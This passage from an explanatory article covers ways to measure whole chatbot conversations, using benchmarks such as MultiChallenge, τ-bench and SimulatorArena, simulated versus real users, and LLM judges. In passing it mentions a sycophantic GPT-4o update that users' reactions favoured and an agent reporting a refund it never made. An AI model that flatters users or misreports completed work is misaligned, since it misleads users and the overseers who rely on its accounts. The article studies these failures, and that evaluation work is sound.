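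Long conversations are a minority, but that is a weak reason to ignore severe harm in them. In WildChat, only 3.7% of conversations went beyond ten turns, and OpenAI describes the high-risk cases in its own tests as uncommon. At that rate, if safeguards failed in one of every thousand conversations longer than ten turns, and in no others, there would be 37 failures in every million conversations. These would barely change an average score, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many of them. Counting turns per conversation also misses people who return to a chatbot every day for short chats.

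For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT researchers analyzed more than 4 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Data on this scale can show which patterns occur and who reports them, but it can't easily show whether the chatbot made people lonelier or lonely people used it more. An experiment that assigned people to different amounts of use could separate the two, but it would have to last long enough for reliance to develop, and researchers can't ethically push vulnerable people toward a harm they expect to find.

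## How should a whole conversation be measured, and who can do the measuring?

A score for a whole conversation should start with whether the user got what they came for. Developers also need to measure how much work that took, whether the success would be repeated, and whether the user or the model deserves the credit.

### Six measures and a worked example

- Success is the share of conversations in which the user reaches their goal.
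- Effort is the number of turns, or minutes, spent for each success.
- Consistency across runs, or pass^*k*, is the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks.
- Recovery is the share of conversations with a mistake by the model in which the model later corrects it.
- Constraint keeping is the share of replies that respect something the user said earlier, among the replies where it matters.
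- Appropriate reliance is the share of users who follow the model's advice when it is right, minus the share who follow it when it is wrong.

If a model succeeds in *c_i* of *n* runs of task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In an invented example, an office uses a chatbot for network problems. Two people try each of three tasks, and everyone mentions early that the router must keep its settings because nobody has the password to set it up again.

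| Conversation | Goal reached | Turns | Minutes | Mistake by the model | Replies that kept the constraint | Final advice | User followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, run 1 | Yes | 3 | 5 | No | 2 of 2 | Right | Yes |
| Laptop, run 2 | Yes | 6 | 12 | Yes, later corrected | 4 of 4 | Right | Yes |
| Printer, run 1 | Yes | 4 | 8 | No | 3 of 3 | Right | Yes |
| Printer, run 2 | No | 9 | 25 | Yes | 5 of 7 | Wrong | Yes |
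| Video calls, run 1 | No | 5 | 10 | No | 4 of 4 | Right | No |
| Video calls, run 2 | Yes | 7 | 20 | Yes | 4 of 5 | Wrong | No |

Four of the six runs succeeded, a success rate of 67%. Only the laptop task succeeded in both runs, so pass^2 is 33%. Pass^2 measures much the same thing as the unreliability that Laban and colleagues report, but here a different user made each of a task's two runs, so some of the variation comes from the users.

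The six conversations took 34 turns and 80 minutes and produced four successes, or 8.5 turns and 20 minutes per success. Averaging over only the successful conversations gives 5 turns and about 11 minutes, because it leaves out the time people wasted on failures.

The difference can be much larger on hard tasks. In Yue, Zhu and colleagues' *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a model has 20 rounds to explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4% of the 46 puzzles, taking an average of 13.3 rounds on the ones it solved. Each failure took all 20 rounds, so the model took about 59 rounds per solved puzzle, including failures.

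The model made a mistake in three conversations and corrected it in one, so its recovery rate is 33%. Two of those three users reached their goal, but one of them did so by ignoring the model's advice and finding the answer in a manual. Counting every success after a mistake as a recovery would raise the rate to 67% by crediting the model with that user's work.

The model kept the constraint in 22 of 25 replies (88%) but broke it at least once in two of the six conversations. Which number matters more depends on how much harm a single violation does. One factory reset would disconnect the office, but an occasional reply in the wrong format is only a nuisance. Ye and colleagues report both kinds of score: a weighted share of the criteria met and the share of responses that meet all of them. For the most serious errors, such as recommending lilies to a cat owner, their benchmark sets both scores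 to zero.

Users followed the advice in three of the four conversations where it was right and in one of the two where it was wrong. Appropriate reliance is the difference between these rates, 75% − 50%, or 25 percentage points. Users who accept all advice score 0, as do users who reject all of it. Developers can compute this only if they know whether the advice was right, which is easy to determine for an exam question and often hard for a personal decision.

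### Why not average the scores of the turns?

Suppose a judge scores every reply in the example from 1 to 10. In the second printer conversation, seven replies get 9 and the two that recommend a factory reset get 4, for an average of 7.9. In the second laptop conversation, five replies get 8 and the one with the mistake gets 5. That average is 7.5, which is lower than the printer conversation's even though the printer conversation failed.

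Pooling the turns of all conversations adds another distortion, since the nine-turn conversation then counts three times as much as the three-turn one.

The failure rate per reply also does not determine how many conversations contain a failure. The earlier estimate, that 53% of 25-reply conversations contain at least one failure when 3% of replies fail, assumed that replies fail independently. The share could be as low as 3% if the failures are concentrated in as few conversations as possible, or as high as 75% if no conversation contains more than one.

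Replies in one conversation are rarely independent. They share a user and a topic, and the model may carry an early misunderstanding through to the end. Treating each reply as a separate observation therefore makes results look too certain. For conversations of *m* turns each, the effective number of observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

where *n* is the total number of turns and *r* the correlation between two turns of the same conversation. With 200 conversations of five turns and a correlation of 0.4, the 1,000 turns are worth about 385 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is too narrow by a factor of 1.6. Developers can avoid the problem by computing one score per conversation, or by resampling whole conversations when they bootstrap. If several runs share a task, they should resample whole tasks.

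### Fixed histories: MultiChallenge

In Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues' *MultiChallenge* (2025), each of 273 tests is a conversation of up to ten turns that ends with a user message, and the tested model writes only the next reply. The tests cover four abilities:

- Following an instruction from the first message throughout, such as never suggesting films with a British age rating of 15 or 18.
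- Applying a detail that the user mentioned in passing, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy, to a later request for dessert recipes.
- Editing the right version of a document after several revisions.
- Staying consistent with earlier replies when the user contradicts them.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used language models to write the conversations. One model planned how to provoke a mistake, another played the user, and a third, chosen at random from six, replied. People then edited the conversations and kept only the tests that at least three of the six models failed.

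A tested model therefore has to continue replies that it didn't write. In one test of consistency, an earlier assistant reply tells the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that all that's left is to choose a book, and the model fails if it agrees. The model's own instructions might have prevented this misunderstanding. The test is useful for showing whether the model checks the transcript before agreeing, but it doesn't show how often the model's own replies would lead to this situation.

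The TurnFlow experiment showed that the replies a model inherits can also determine whether it passes, so a fixed history is best suited to testing for mistakes that depend on the user's messages, such as forgetting an allergy the user mentioned.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.4%. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* put Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 63.4% and GPT-5 with 63.2%. The update also changed the judge and revised 54 tasks, so some of the rise since launch may come from changes to the test. Models did best at applying details the user had mentioned, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 82.0%. They did worst at editing earlier versions, where the best score was 57.5%.

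The top three models' scores are so close that Gupta and Siegel wonder whether 66% is a soft ceiling for current methods, but the closeness is weak evidence of one. With 273 tests, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than the gap between first and third place.

### Live conversations: τ-bench

τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in 2024, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A simulated user asks the tested model, acting as a customer-service agent, to change an order or a flight. The agent can look up and alter records but has to follow the company's rules. A task counts as a success if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has given the user the required information.

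This kind of check ignores how well the agent writes. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version, checks whether the agent opened the dispute or froze the card. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) applies the same idea to 555 customer-record tasks and also checks that the agent leaves protected records alone. Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of these tasks, and the leading ones had similar success rates but differed sharply in cost.

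The table shows recent τ-bench results for GPT-5.5. The retail and airline figures come from Tao, Tao and Wang's *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), with GPT-4.1 simulating the user. The banking figures come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which describes a newer set of tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents for the rules that apply.

| Tasks | Average success | All four runs succeed (pass^4) |
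|---|---|---|
| Retail | 77.5% | 46.0% |
| Airline | 63.5% | 28.5% |
| Banking | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The retail pass^4 of 46.0% is higher than the 36% (0.775⁴) that would be expected if every task were equally hard and the runs independent, because some tasks are easy and the model completes them every time. On a task with mixed results, the model succeeds in at most three of the four runs, so at least (77.5 − 46.0) / 0.75, or 42%, of the retail tasks had mixed results. A company that tested each of these tasks once could not have known whether the next customer with the same request would get help.

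A change can improve consistency more than it improves the average. When Tao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 keep a record of the user's goals, the known facts and the rules in force, its average on retail tasks rose by 3 points and its pass^4 by 5. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu (2026) presents in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, tests whether an agent can complete a task twenty times in a row, rather than four. An agent that succeeds in 95% of independent runs would do this only 36% of the time.

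Scores on the banking tasks have risen quickly. GPT-5.2 led with 25.5% in March 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* has since reported 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. Sierra reports that leading models often exceed 80% on the older tasks.

The older tasks were difficult partly because some answer keys were wrong. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from a Princeton University leaderboard, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The others had problems such as a wrong passenger detail in the expected result or a required action that the airline's own rules forbid. Sierra has also corrected many of the original tasks. Even an exact check of the database can be wrong if the expected outcome is wrong. Scores from before and after these corrections are not comparable.

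More realistic conditions can lower scores on the same kind of task. Sierra's voice version adds accents, background noise and callers who interrupt. Text models that don't reason step by step succeeded about 54% of the time, while voice agents succeeded 31% to 51% of the time with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address and could not confirm who was calling.

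### SimulatorArena: comparing simulated users with people

A live test needs someone to play the user, and people are slow and expensive. To test how well a language model can take their place, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine chat models for *SimulatorArena*. In 450 conversations, the model tutored the worker on a math problem, and in the other 459, they wrote a document together. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes, and each worker rated the model from 1 to 10.

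Simulated users then held conversations about the same problems and documents, and GPT-4o rated the models from the transcripts. The researchers divided each task's conversations into 27 groups by model and by difficulty or document type, and compared the average ratings.

| | Math tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, simulated user told to reason first | 89.5 | 123.9 |
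| Words per message, simulated user with a profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profile describes one real user's habits, such as message length and how readily they ask for clarification. For documents, it also includes their background and preferences. Adding the profile made the simulated users less wordy and their conversations a better guide to people's ratings.

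The correlations may overstate how well the method works. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulated user was supposed to match, so the profile may partly reflect how that person reacted to that particular model. They also picked the best of ten set-ups for each task using the same data. With only 27 groups, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.89, even if the groups are independent.

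Some of the disagreement comes from the judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the person with a simulated user lowered the correlation a little for tutoring (to 0.77) and more for document writing (to 0.70), where the user has to supply most of the content.

In 34 cases, two people worked on the same math problem with the same model. Their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of these pairs, and in 35% one person got the right answer and the other didn't. One conversation per task is therefore weak evidence of how the next user will fare.

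Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to compare 18 models. The results show that the user's experience of a conversation and its outcome need separate scores. For document writing, 17 of the 18 models received an average interaction rating between 8.82 and 9.10, so the rating hardly separated them. In tutoring, GPT-4.1 was rated slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (8.87 against 8.70), but simulated students tutored by Claude solved 90% of the problems, while those tutored by GPT-4.1 solved only 76%.

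### How far do simulated users differ from real ones?

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated users with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose models that played the customer than it did with people.

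The simulated users made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated users tended to supply names and order numbers at once, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. ChatBench and the medical study by Bean and colleagues also found that untrained simulated users succeeded more often than people did.

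Zhou and colleagues summarize the differences by averaging six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behavior, one compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and one compares the users' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not consistently more realistic, and telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

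The separate parts of the index show that a simulated user can produce realistic success rates without sounding human. GPT-4o was far from human in style, but its average error in matching the agent's success rates was 0.096, close to the 0.081 measured between groups of people.

The choice of simulated user can change a score as much as the choice of agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the simulated user. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was its number of successes, from zero to five, in five earlier runs with a simulated user.

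With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below its 50% average in simulated runs of these tasks. The differences were larger for some groups of tasks with the same simulated success rate. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, and in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

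Chance explains some of the first discrepancy. A task on which the simulated user would succeed one time in five has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs, so the "0%" group probably includes tasks that are hard but not impossible. This effect doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39% well, although with only three tasks per level, a single unusual task could change the result considerably.

Testing with a single simulated user also misses differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points. These groups differ in more than dialect, but the gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences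 between the four countries were small and could be due to chance.

### When the user and the database disagree

Users' judgments of a conversation can disagree with a check of its outcome. After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed. By these figures, they were no more likely to report success when the database was right than when it was wrong.

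The customer's judgment and the database check can both be wrong. A customer may believe an agent that reports a refund it never made, and this version of τ-bench contained faulty answer keys. The two also measure different things. When the rules forbid what the customer wants, a correct refusal passes the database check but leaves the customer without it. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. A developer should record both results, because booking the wrong flight for a satisfied customer is a different problem from annoying a customer while booking the right one.

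Simulated users and judges give a third kind of rating, which can differ from people's. Given the same survey as people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than they did, on a scale only two points wide. It also overstated by 0.83 points how willing people would be to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task was complete.

### Can a judge read the whole transcript?

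Judging is harder when the evidence lies several turns back. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave a judge the full conversation, the tested model's reply and a description of what counts as failure. The judge agreed with experienced human raters only 37% of the time. The researchers then had people write one yes-or-no question for each test, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Given that question and the reply, the judge agreed with the raters 94% of the time.

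Most replies failed, so both agreement rates should be compared with a baseline. The six models passed only about 23% of the tests on average, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with people about 77% of the time, and one that passed every reply about 23%. The judge without a rubric agreed with people 37% of the time, which means it passed most of the bad replies. Agreement of 94% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.83, which is still very good.

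The rubric works because the judge no longer has to read the transcript. A person has already found the allergy in an early message and turned it into a question about the last reply. This suits a fixed history, where the rubric's writer knows in advance what matters. In a live conversation, a rubric can cover requirements known beforehand, such as the correct final record, but not mistakes that nobody anticipated.

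Ye and colleagues take the same approach with conversations of up to 76 turns. They settle the correct answer and the scoring criteria before adding the irrelevant turns, and an audit then checks that the additions haven't changed the answer. For tasks with many exact requirements, a program does the scoring instead of a judge.

MultiChallenge conversations average about 1,200 words, so a judge's results there are only a rough guide to its performance on transcripts many times as long. A model that fails to use an early detail when replying may well miss it when judging. A developer can test this by planting a known mistake at the start, middle or end of transcripts of different lengths and counting how often the judge finds it. If the judge misses early mistakes more often than later ones, long conversations will look better than they are. Judging the conversation in parts could help, as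 long as each part comes with a list of what the user has said so far.

### What can ordinary use reveal?

A company with a chatbot already has millions of real conversations. Users rephrase a question, correct the model, rate a reply or leave, and each may be a sign of how well the model is doing, but all four are ambiguous. A rephrased question can mean that the model misunderstood, or that its answer helped the user think of a better question. Users can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the τ-bench participants who were content with failed tasks would have left no corrections.

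Comparing such signals between models is risky if the models receive different requests. Suppose users correct the better of two models in 8% of easy conversations and 25% of hard ones, and the weaker model in 10% and 30%. If people take their hard problems to the better model, 70% of its conversations might be hard, compared with 30% of the weaker model's. Users would then correct the better model in 19.9% of conversations overall and the weaker one in 16%, which makes the better model look worse. Assigning users to models at random removes this problem, but it doesn't make the signal more valid. For example, although OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update compared the two versions fairly, the user reactions it measured favored flattery.

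Votes depend on who casts them. On SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, people choose between two anonymous replies during their own conversations, according to Scale AI's *2025 model awards*. The requests are real, and people can vote late in a conversation. But contributors are unpaid volunteers who get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). This offer probably attracts heavy users. Voters also judge only one step at a time, even when they have the whole conversation in mind.

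Automatic filters can pick out conversations for people to read, but they make mistakes. Of the 1,875 flagged conversations that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 28% contained no substantive problem. The filter is still useful for finding examples of problems, but it can't measure the chatbot's failure rate by itself. To estimate that rate, a developer would also have to check a random sample of the conversations the filter didn't flag.

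Logs also record only what happened. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that they can't show how a user would have responded if the model had asked a question instead of answering. To learn that, developers need a new conversation with a simulated or real user.

### What each method costs and can answer

In SimulatorArena, a conversation with a simulated user cost 9 or 10 cents, while one with a person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for creating a document. Collecting the human conversations cost about $10,000 in total, or $11 each, so the $5.33 and $6.50 figures leave out some of the expense. For MultiChallenge, people took about 74 minutes to edit a test drafted by language models, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. At 74 minutes each, the full set of 273 tests took about 335 hours, but testing another model requires only 273 replies and 273 short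 verdicts.

| Method | Main cost | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history with a rubric for each test | About an hour of human work per test, then very little per model | Does the model use what is already in the conversation? |
| Live conversation with a simulated user | About 10 cents per conversation | Which model does better with this kind of user, and how consistently? |
| Check of the final records | Writing and auditing the correct outcome of each task | Did the agent do what it should have done? |
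| Live conversation with paid people | $5 to $11 per conversation | Do people succeed, and what do they think of the help? |
| Logs of ordinary use | Little to collect, but people have to read and label a sample | Which problems occur in practice? |
| Random assignment of real users to two versions | Some users get the worse version | Which version changes what users do? |

At SimulatorArena's prices, $1,000 buys about 10,000 simulated conversations or 170 with people. For a success rate near 64%, the simulated conversations give a 95% interval of about ±1 point and the human ones about ±7. But with some simulated users in the τ-bench study, the measured success rate was 14 points too high, and running more conversations with the same simulated user would not have reduced that error.

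Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the models rank in the same order with people as with simulated users, the developer can place more trust in the larger comparison. If the tasks given to people are a random sample, the developer can also use the results to correct the simulated success rate, just as they can use a few human labels to correct a judge's scores.
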